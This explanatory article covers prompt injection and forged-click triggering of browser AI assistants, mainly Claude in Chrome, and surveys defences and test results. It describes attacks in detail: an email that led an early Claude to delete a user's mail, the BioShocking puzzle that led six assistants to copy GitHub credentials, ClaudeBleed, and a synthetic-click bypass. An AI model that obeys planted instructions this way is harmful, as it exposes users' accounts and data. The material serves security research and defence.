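# Prompt injection and forged user actions in AI assistants

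## How a browser assistant takes requests, reads pages and asks for approval

A browser assistant is an AI model that can use a web browser to read pages, click, type and move between tabs on a person's behalf. Attackers can misuse it in two ways. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the assistant reads, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. In unauthorised triggering, they forge the click, message or approval that a user would give to start a task, so the assistant acts on what appears to be the user's own request. A program that fakes a click can therefore make an assistant read someone's mail even if the assistant ignores every hostile instruction on the page. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw that allowed unauthorised triggering in Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic.

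The two attacks reach the model by different routes, and an ordinary, harmless request passes along both of them.

### One request, from the click to the summary

Suppose a user has Gmail open in Chrome. She clicks the Claude icon in the browser's toolbar, which opens a side panel beside the page, and types "summarise my unread email". The panel belongs to the extension, a program she has added to her browser. The extension sends her words to the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), drawing on work by the firm Forever Security, describes the same division in Gemini Live in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon. In each, a "body" in the browser can see the screen and act, and a "brain" on the company's servers directs it.

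The model cannot look at the inbox by itself, so it answers with a tool call, a structured request for the extension to do something, such as capture the tab or open a message. The extension does it and sends back a tool result, which the model uses to choose the next step. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for web agents in general. At each step, the software sends the model the original task and the content of the current page, and the model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". In the email example, the cycle repeats message by message until the model has enough information to write the summary in the panel.

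Some agents read a page's underlying structure, some read screenshots, and some do both. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. Here that would include the subject lines of messages the user has already read and did not ask about.

Gmail does not ask for a password, because the user logged in earlier and the extension works inside that session. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents the use of existing logins as a selling point, since it lets Claude work in internal dashboards and vendor portals it isn't otherwise connected to. Shapira and colleagues contrast extension-based agents with agents that launch a fresh browser on the user's machine, without her cookies or saved passwords, and with agents that run in an isolated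 browser on a remote server. In a fresh browser, "summarise my unread email" would stop at the login page until the user signed in. An extension can skip that step because it inherits whatever access the browser already has, but a request that did not come from the user could use the same access.

### Origins, extensions and shared pages

Browsers have long restricted what code can access based on its origin. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a web address. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site count as two origins because their schemes and ports differ. Browsers generally stop a script from one origin from reading pages from another, so that people can visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions elsewhere. For example, a script on a recipe site cannot read the user's Gmail in another tab.

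The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that a person who copies text from one page and pastes it into another does not violate the policy, because she knows about the transfer and has authorised it. An assistant fits neither case well, because it is software but moves information as a person does, by reading one page and typing into another. It also keeps an interaction history, a record of instructions, observations and replies, so data from one site stays available to it after it moves to another. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and found that they carried data across origins even without an attack.

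Permissions give extensions powers that ordinary web pages lack. Claude in Chrome requires fifteen, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* gives a reason for each. The "scripting" permission lets Claude read the text of web pages. The most important permission, "debugger", lets the extension click buttons, type and take screenshots. Most extensions need far less access. An ad blocker, for example, mainly needs to change the pages the user visits, which it does partly through content scripts.

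A content script is code that an extension runs inside a web page. According to Google's developer documentation, it can read the page, change it and pass information to its parent extension. The developer specifies the addresses where the script should run, and the extension needs permission for those sites, but neither the sites nor other extensions have to agree. By default, Chrome runs each content script in an "isolated world", where its variables cannot collide with those of the page or of other extensions. But all scripts in the page share its DOM (document object model), the live structure of text, buttons and forms. If one extension adds a button to a page, another extension's content script can find that button and act on it.

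The parts of this system communicate by sending messages. A content script can message the background part of its own extension, which has stronger permissions. One extension can message another, and a web page can message an extension if the extension's developer has put the page's address on a list. Google notes that if the developer declares no list, every other extension may connect, but no web page may. A page that isn't on a list can still reach an extension by leaving a message in the shared page for the extension's content script to pick up and forward.

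Browser assistants rely on these connections so that the company's website can work with the assistant in the browser. According to The Hacker News, the "body" in each of the five products accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as Google's Gemini site for Chrome. For Claude in Chrome, the site is claude.ai, where clicking certain buttons can open the side panel with a prewritten request loaded.

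"Trusted" here means only that the page's address passed the receiving software's check, and the address belongs to the page as a whole. Suppose the user has also installed a grammar checker and allowed it to change text on every site. Its content script then runs on claude.ai too. From its isolated world, the script can add or alter anything in the shared page, and its developer may also choose to run a script in the page's own world, alongside the site's code. The assistant's extension still receives the right address, so the address is good evidence of where a message came from but poor evidence of whose code composed it. Google's *Message passing* addresses a related weakness by warning developers to assume that an attacker might have crafted any message from a content script, and to limit the privileged actions that such messages can trigger.

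### The user channel and the content channel

Besides the company's standing instructions, the model receives input through two channels. The user channel carries the user's requests and approvals, and the content channel carries web pages, emails, files and tool results.

In the email example, the user channel carries the request "summarise my unread email" and the user's click if Claude asks for permission to open Gmail. The content channel carries the screenshot of the inbox and the text of every message Claude opens, however that text is phrased. If a colleague has written "forward this to the whole team" in one of those messages, the request belongs in Claude's summary but gives Claude no reason to forward anything.

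*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts, from "conversational inputs" such as documents, search results and tool results. Claude should treat instructions inside those inputs as information, not as commands it must follow. Because the distinction depends on the type of material rather than who supplied it, instructions in an email still count as information when the user shares that email with Claude.

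This rule applies once the model knows which channel a piece of text came through, but it doesn't help the model check whether the text was sorted correctly. The model cannot observe the keyboard or mouse. It receives some text that the surrounding software has marked as the user's and other text marked as a tool result, and it has to take those labels largely on trust. The constitution treats "user" as a role that different parties can fill. When one instance of Claude hands parts of a job to other instances, it acts as their operator or user, with no person typing at that point.

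Requests can also enter the user channel in several ways. A user can start a request to Claude in Chrome from the side panel, Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Code (the company's programming tool) or a button on claude.ai. A prompt the user saved weeks earlier and scheduled to run every morning can start one too, possibly while the user is away from the computer. In each case, the software needs a way to verify that the request came from the user.

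### The approval step and the autonomous modes

Between the request and the summary, the user channel may include an approval step, where the assistant stops and asks the user to allow an action. In an autonomous mode, the assistant acts without asking each time.

Claude in Chrome's approval settings have changed as the extension has reached more users. Anthropic gave it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), opened a beta version to all paying customers that December. In mid-July 2026 the default setting was still "Ask before acting", with "Act without asking" as the alternative. By the general release on 26 August 2026, Anthropic had renamed both modes and added a third between them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the three modes as follows, with their effect on the email request added here.

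| Mode | Former name | Before each action | Effect on the email request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | Claude pauses and the user allows or denies | The user has to approve before Claude reads the inbox |
| Automatically approve | None | An automatic check blocks the action, lets it run or has Claude ask | Reading the inbox fits the request, so it would normally go ahead without a question |
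| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | No pause and no automatic check | Claude works through to the summary |

Manual approval depends on the version of the side panel. In the older version, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, and the user approves the whole plan. The newer version runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday work. There, Claude asks about each action instead of proposing a plan, and the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Allowing everything on a website removes most later questions about it.

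The newer panel starts in "Automatically approve", so someone who installs the extension now and keeps the default settings will see fewer approval boxes than a user did in July. Reports from July that describe asking as the default do not apply to the newer panel.

An action classifier replaces the user's click. This separate model checks each proposed action before it runs and blocks any that don't match what the user originally asked for. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains its design. The classifier there receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that hostile text on a page cannot influence the classifier, and removes the assistant's own prose so that the assistant cannot persuade it to allow an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total,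 the system stops and asks the human for input. The browser version is slightly more exposed because its check can also see the latest screenshot, which may contain any text a page displays.

Anthropic argues for automatic approval partly on the grounds that repeated permission prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably harmless, but it does suggest that people who routinely click "allow" may not reliably catch a request they should refuse.

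In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations, enter potentially sensitive information into websites or delete things permanently. It is prohibited from making purchases, creating accounts, making financial trades or carrying out instructions found in emails or web content. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide also prohibited permanent deletion, but the current one lets the user allow it. The general rules neither prohibit reading mail nor require explicit permission for it, and they treat summarising someone's inbox as ordinary work. However, Claude asks before it opens financial sites, and some other sites require approval for every action.

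## Prompt injection as hostile instructions in what the assistant reads

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that a browser assistant reads, such as web pages, emails, shared documents or tab titles. While working on a genuine request from the user, the assistant comes across these instructions, which are meant to make it follow the attacker instead of the user.

### Direct and indirect injection

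The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, did not translate a text because the text contained an instruction to write something else. Software built on GPT-3 joined the developer's instructions and the customer's text into one prompt. Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, an old flaw in web forms that lets a visitor's text run as a database command.

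In these early cases, the attacker typed directly to the model, and the developer lost control of it. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules. In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to converse with the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) with demonstrations against several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. They found that text on the page could steer the assistant even if the user couldn't see it. Attackers could also plant text where a search would find it, or send it to the victim by email.

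Indirect prompt injection is the main danger for browser assistants because the attacker is someone other than the user and wants to use accounts that only the user can open.

### Why it works

Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023, he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models work.

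The difficulty is that a model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers label each stretch as the user's, a tool's and so on, and training teaches the model to give some labels more authority than others. But no separate mechanism enforces this, so a sentence labelled as a tool result can still influence the next step just as the user's own sentence would.

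David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a pessimistic conclusion from this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker gets it to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should concentrate on limiting what a fooled model can do.

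Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured role confusion in models' internal activity. They put passages of ordinary web text under five different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical under each label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With the correct labels in place, the classifier assigned the reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its label.

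That account also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most. In another experiment, ordinary planted commands mostly failed, but adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Rewriting such reasoning in a different style, without changing the argument, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

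The attack experiments used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models resist better. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a planted command, which helps in judging the newer models. It may recognise that the text came from a web page, or it may recognise a familiar attack. Only the first ability would protect it from a new attack.

### An email that gets messages deleted

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes an attack that worked on an early version of the extension. While going through a user's inbox, Claude read a message that appeared to come from the user's employer. It asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed.

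Once Claude had opened the message, the text was part of the input it used to work out its next step. Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking, and explained that it was acting "as requested by the security team".

The mail service received ordinary clicks from a logged-in session, so it had no basis for blocking them. The email claimed the authority of a security team, not of the user, and told Claude to skip the approval step. Nothing in the user channel was false. Claude should have told the user about the request and left the emails alone. After Anthropic added new safeguards, Claude identified the message as likely phishing and did not act on it.

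This attack worked only because the model treated the email as genuine, no filter caught it, and nothing checked the mass deletion against the user's request. The same model also read the email and chose the next action. Each of the main defences tries to remove one of these conditions.

### What each defence inspects and assumes

Training aims to improve the model's own judgement. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for spotting and refusing them. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it adds any attack that beats a current model to a library used to train later ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, built with reinforcement learning, that tries to find weaknesses in OpenAI's browser before criminals do.

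This approach depends on lessons from past attacks carrying over to new ones, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but 96% succeeded when a search program adjusted the attacks to the model's responses.

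Scanners inspect incoming content separately. In Claude in Chrome, classifiers that Anthropic calls probes check each tool result. If one detects a likely attack, the software warns Claude to be suspicious of the content and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting. Scanners depend on hostile text looking hostile, and much of it doesn't. Nasr and colleagues got past one detector with a bland note about a company policy on rescheduled meetings. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors they tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

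*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, also tested PIGuard. PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed list but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. The two studies used different attackers, so the gap between 71% and 28% is weak evidence about PIGuard itself. In both studies, though, testing on a fixed list made PIGuard look far safer than it was. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

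The action classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request, so a vague request gives it less information to judge by. A mass deletion doesn't match a request for a summary of unread email, but it might match a request to tidy up the inbox. The method relies on harmful actions looking inconsistent with the request, and on the request coming from the user. If an attacker forges the request too, the classifier has no genuine request to compare the action with.

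The best evidence on action classifiers comes from Claude Code. Willison summarises a study of 1,053 paid testers in which Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier would have blocked 89% of the commands and let through about one in nine.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such an attack on Claude Code, which he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the clean-up. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed instructions planted by the attacker. But an injected instruction could ask for the same kind of innocent-looking steps.

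### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

With training, scanning and action checks, the same model still reads hostile text and chooses the next step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025, splits those jobs between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, clearly explains the original design. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can only return values, such as a date or a summary, for the program to store.

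For the request "summarise my unread email", the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the result. The mailbox-hygiene email could spoil the summary, but it could not cause a deletion, because the program contains no deletion step and the email cannot add one.

Separating the models, as Willison proposed in 2023, doesn't protect the values passed to tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a file to the address in a colleague's latest message. An attacker who controls the message could supply a different address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels before a tool runs.

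Even then, hostile text keeps some influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents and shows that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan but can determine which planned steps run. If the plan includes forwarding any message marked urgent, an attacker can get a message forwarded by marking it urgent. The plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, so CaMeL also needs that instruction to be genuine.

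This approach is hard to apply to web browsing, because a planner that can't look at a page can't easily decide in advance which buttons to press. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it hard to prove beforehand where information will go. However, companies can use CaMeL without retraining the model or having access to its internals. *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences against adaptive attacks, also found that some provided protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

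Simpler restrictions can also help. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison favours fixed rules like these because no AI model decides when to apply them. Such rules can still have gaps. In July 2026 he described how Ayush Paul got around Anthropic's restrictions on which web addresses Claude's chat assistant could open and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

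### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published three main sets of results for its browser assistant. The attacks changed each time, as did the models.

| Published | Attacks | Model and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version, before new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Same | Pilot version, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% |
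| November 2025 | Same | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 5 with probes and action classifier | 0% |
| August 2026 | Same | Fable 5 with probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

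Anthropic ran the August 2025 tests in autonomous mode, so no user was there to refuse a bad action. It also tried a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, including invisible form fields and instructions in web addresses or tab titles. The new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called the main result, 11.2%, "still a catastrophic failure rate".

For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The safeguards from the pilot reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic said that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

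By August 2026 an older set of attacks had stopped working on the newest models, even without probes or classifiers, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder set. With the best safeguards from November 2025, Opus 4.5 had let through 1.4% of attacks in the earlier test, but it let through 16.7% in the new one. The results depend heavily on who designs the attacks, so the table does not show a steady decline from 23.6% to zero.

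The August 2026 results allow a fair comparison between models because Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 faced the same test. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, which suggests that training has made a real difference. With the probes and action classifier added, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic found that the few attacks that worked on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios. These percentages cover only attacks that reached the model, since Claude sometimes finished a task without opening the hostile page.

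Anthropic's current safety guidance gives a still lower figure of under 0.08% for the extension running Opus 4.8. Much like the November test, this one combined known techniques, so it isn't directly comparable with the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic also warns users on the same page that "the risk is not zero".

In all of these tests, the instructions are hidden in content the assistant reads while it works on a genuine request from its user. Academic research usually makes the same assumption. Under the standard rules, as set out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker can write anything into the material the agent reads but can't change the user's task, the standing instructions, the model or the software that carries out its actions. A low attack success rate under those rules is evidence only about hostile content.

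### BioShocking

In mid-2026 the security firm LayerX demonstrated an attack that worked on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude in Chrome. LayerX named it BioShocking after *BioShock*, a video game whose main character follows orders because he has been brainwashed.

The researchers built a web page with a puzzle and asked each assistant to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as five for two plus two, and the assistants learned to give them. The last stage sent them to the user's private code repository on GitHub, where they copied login credentials and passed them to the page. The credentials were harmless test data, but in a real attack the page could have sent the assistants to anything the user was logged in to. None of the six assistants recognised the final step as a breach of its safety rules.

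BioShocking avoids some of the signs that defences look for. The user had asked the assistant to play the game, so following the page's instructions was part of the job. No sentence had to tell the assistant to ignore its user. The attack gradually changed what seemed acceptable, and by the time the assistant reached the repository, taking the credentials looked like the way to win. An action classifier might still flag this, because a puzzle shouldn't require someone's passwords. LayerX recommends the simpler safeguard of asking the user before copying data from any site where she is logged in.

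LayerX gave no success rates, so its result can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages. The result also predates Anthropic's latest safeguards. LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic in January 2026 and later listed Anthropic's fix as failed. *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper, 2026) covered the findings on 1 July, almost two months before Anthropic released automatic approval for the browser. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by then. According to LayerX, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of the other three browsers never replied.

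### Attackers that adapt

Most defences look good against a fixed list of attacks, partly because their developers often know what is on it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could see what failed and try again. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. People did even better than the automated attackers in a selected group of scenarios, where the search program succeeded in 69% and the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

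However, a failed adaptive attack does little to prove that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against injection and reports trying a program meant to improve its attacks by learning from partial success. Against most of the models, the program never achieved even partial success, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers declined to count this as evidence that their defence was robust.

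Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind. Sixteen AI agents worked in teams of two, shared notes and studied one another's best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Each of the 100 scenarios gave the target model an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attackers had to make it use an unrelated tool, for example to record someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals because a model might refuse to steal a password on the grounds that theft is wrong, which would hide that it would otherwise have followed instructions in a tool result.

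The attacks failed against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, in 66 of the 100 scenarios. They failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10, and against three leading open-weight models in one each. The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. Weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, while a copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within the same limit.

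Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and they did not test Claude. In a smaller experiment with those protections on, a variant of their attacker found working injections against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 tries each. A real attacker may not get hundreds of chances to refine one email against the exact assistant a victim uses, but could practise first on their own copy of the product. Better models will make that practice more productive.

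### Whether injection can be eliminated

Some people at Anthropic think the problem is close to solved, at least for programming. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in mid-2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace most user approvals. Willison reports that Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

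In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and trick it into revealing a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection since 2022, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he advises against using an assistant where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

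OpenAI has been more cautious in public. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. But the same post, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, also says OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by finding and fixing attacks quickly. David C goes further and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place to use a language model.

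Both sides accept that attacks have become harder and that some may still work. They disagree about how much a test with no successful attacks can prove. The Google DeepMind results favour the sceptics, because no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded until it faced a better attacker. Nobody has shown that a better attacker can beat Claude with all its safeguards on, but 720 failed attempts can't rule it out.

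A guarantee would have to come from the design of the system. In CaMeL, for example, hostile text can't add steps to the plan, however persuasive it is. Even that guarantee is limited, because an attacker who can't make the assistant delete a user's email may still be able to make it misreport what the email says.

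## Unauthorised triggering and the forged-click flaw in Claude in Chrome

Even CaMeL protects the user only if the request it starts from is genuine. In unauthorised triggering, the request is not genuine, because an assistant's task is started or approved without the user having asked for it.

An attacker usually triggers an assistant without authorisation by forging a user action, which is a click, message or approval that the attacker's program makes and the assistant's software accepts as the user's. This works only if the program can reach a place where the software waits for user input and the software fails to detect that the input didn't come from the user. The model is not involved in either step, and it receives the request already labelled as the user's.

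Under this definition, a task is authorised if the user asked for it, whether or not she is at the keyboard when it runs. If she schedules a prompt to run every morning, the task is authorised even when it starts while she is asleep. If she clicks the wrong button, the task is still authorised because she made the click, even if the result surprises her. If another program presses that button while she is reading the news, the task is unauthorised, even if she runs it every day and would have agreed to it.

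When attackers combine a forged action with their own text, it is hard to tell which caused the damage. A flaw that Manifold Security published in July 2026 comes close to isolating the forged action. Ax Sharma, the company's head of research, found it. SecurityWeek's *Manifold Raises $8 Million for AI Detection and Response* describes Manifold as a Californian startup, founded in 2025, whose product shows security teams what AI agents are doing on their organisation's computers. Manifold has a commercial reason to publicise risky agents, but anyone can check its main technical claims against the extension's code, as The Hacker News did.

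### Nine tasks and a button

The flaw remained after an earlier fix. In late April 2026, LayerX found that another extension could use claude.ai to send Claude in Chrome any prompt, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News, which published the fullest account of Manifold's findings, Anthropic built the list of tasks into the extension. A page could trigger a task on the list but could no longer write the prompt.

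Three of the nine were practice prompts for new users. Three worked with the food-delivery service DoorDash, the sales database Salesforce and the property site Zillow, and the last three with Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that in the Gmail task, Claude read the inbox, picked out promotional messages and clicked their unsubscribe links. IT-Branschen's *Security flaw in Claude for Chrome could trigger AI workflows* describes three other tasks, in which Claude would open the user's latest document and read its comments, search the user's calendar for free time and create meetings, or update sales leads in Salesforce and convert them into business opportunities. Several of the tasks could therefore change the user's accounts as well as read them.

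The list made the extension safer by limiting attackers to nine tasks that Anthropic designed for its own customers, rather than letting them send any prompt and ask for anything Claude can do. But as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out, Anthropic had not limited who could request those tasks.

A user normally starts one of these tasks by clicking a button on claude.ai, where Claude in Chrome runs a content script that listens for clicks on the button. After a click, the script reads the button's label, which names a task, and checks it against the list. If the label matches one of the nine tasks, the script messages the rest of the extension, which opens the side panel with the corresponding prompt already loaded.

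None of those steps verifies that the user clicked. The list limits which tasks can start, and the site's address shows only that the click happened on claude.ai. Another extension with permission to run there can add a suitable button to the shared page and generate a click on it. Claude's script then opens the panel because the button is the right kind and has an approved task attached.

Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code typed into the browser's developer console on claude.ai. The log showed that the click was synthetic, but Claude in Chrome accepted it anyway. The test did not use a rogue extension, but a click created by another extension's content script on the same page would reach the same listener and also be marked as synthetic.

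### What isTrusted records

The mark in the log was isTrusted, a flag that the browser attaches to every event on a page. The browser sets it to true when a person clicks or taps, and to false when a script creates the click. Scripts can read the flag but cannot change it, so a rogue extension can't relabel its own click as genuine.

Browsers deliver both user and scripted clicks to the code on a page, because scripts create clicks for many harmless reasons, such as automated website testing. Developers who need to tell them apart have to check the flag. The difference hardly matters for most buttons, because a script that can click "next page" could usually have loaded that page itself. The button on claude.ai was different because clicking it started a second program with access to the user's other tabs and accounts.

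The flag records how an event came about, but not which script created a synthetic click or what a person meant by a real one. A value of false is therefore good evidence that nobody clicked, but a value of true is weaker evidence that the user wanted the task. This leaves open whether checking the flag would be enough. In Manifold's test, the browser correctly marked the click as synthetic, but Claude in Chrome did not check the flag, so this limitation played no part.

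Because the content script did not read the flag, it could not pass it on. The side panel received the choice of the Gmail task, and the model then received the Gmail prompt, but neither message showed that a script had made the click. Sharma therefore proposed adding one line to ignore synthetic clicks before the content script does anything else. Any later check would have lacked the flag, the only information that distinguished the forged click from a real one.

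### A prompt that Anthropic wrote

In the mailbox-hygiene attack on the pilot version, Claude acted on an email that the attacker had written. In Manifold's attack, the attacker wrote no text and chose only which of nine tasks to run and when to start it. Anthropic had written the prompt that Claude received.

Suppose a user clicks the Gmail button on Monday, and a rogue extension forges the same click on Tuesday. The panel loads the same prompt both times, and if Claude then opens the inbox and unsubscribes from a shop's newsletter, it is doing the task correctly on both days. Claude cannot detect the forgery from the prompt, because the only difference is how the click was made, and the model never receives that information.

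Manifold got the same result with the side panel set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable. This is largely expected, because the click handler runs before any model is involved, and it does not show that the models failed. The choice of model made more difference against prompt injection. In Anthropic's August tests, Opus 5 resisted injected instructions much better than Opus 4.5 did.

Before May, an attacker using ClaudeBleed forged the source of a request and wrote its text, so a filter might have caught the text or the model might have refused it. Anthropic's repair, the nine-task list, removed the attacker's text but left the forged source in place. Any attack that still worked must therefore have done so without persuading the model of anything.

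An attacker could also supply text for Claude to read, for example by emailing the victim shortly before forging a click on the Gmail task, so that Claude reads the hostile message when the attacker chooses. That would add prompt injection to unauthorised triggering, and Claude's defences against injection would apply to the email. Manifold's demonstration did not need prompt injection, but the company still listed the flaw as indirect prompt injection in a standard catalogue of risks to AI applications, a label that is open to dispute.

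In May, in a comment on ClaudeBleed that longform.social reposted, Sharma argued that "monitoring AI agents at the prompt layer is fundamentally insufficient". His July finding supports this better than ClaudeBleed did, because a monitor could look for a strange prompt in ClaudeBleed, whereas the July attack used a prompt that Anthropic had approved. Manifold also warned, according to TechRadar, that this kind of abuse may be hard to detect because browser activity and network connections can look normal. That seems right for monitoring from outside the browser, since to Gmail the attack would look like a logged-in user opening her own mail. A monitor inside the page could still check isTrusted for signs of the attack.

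### What the attacker needed and could gain

An ordinary website could not carry out this attack. The attacker needed code running on claude.ai. In practice, this meant persuading the user to install a malicious extension with permission to run there, or taking control of one already installed. Antipov (2026), in *Расширение Claude научили читать чужую почту*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, correctly attributes the attack to a script from another extension, but the subheading wrongly gives the impression that any open tab could secretly intercept the reader's correspondence.

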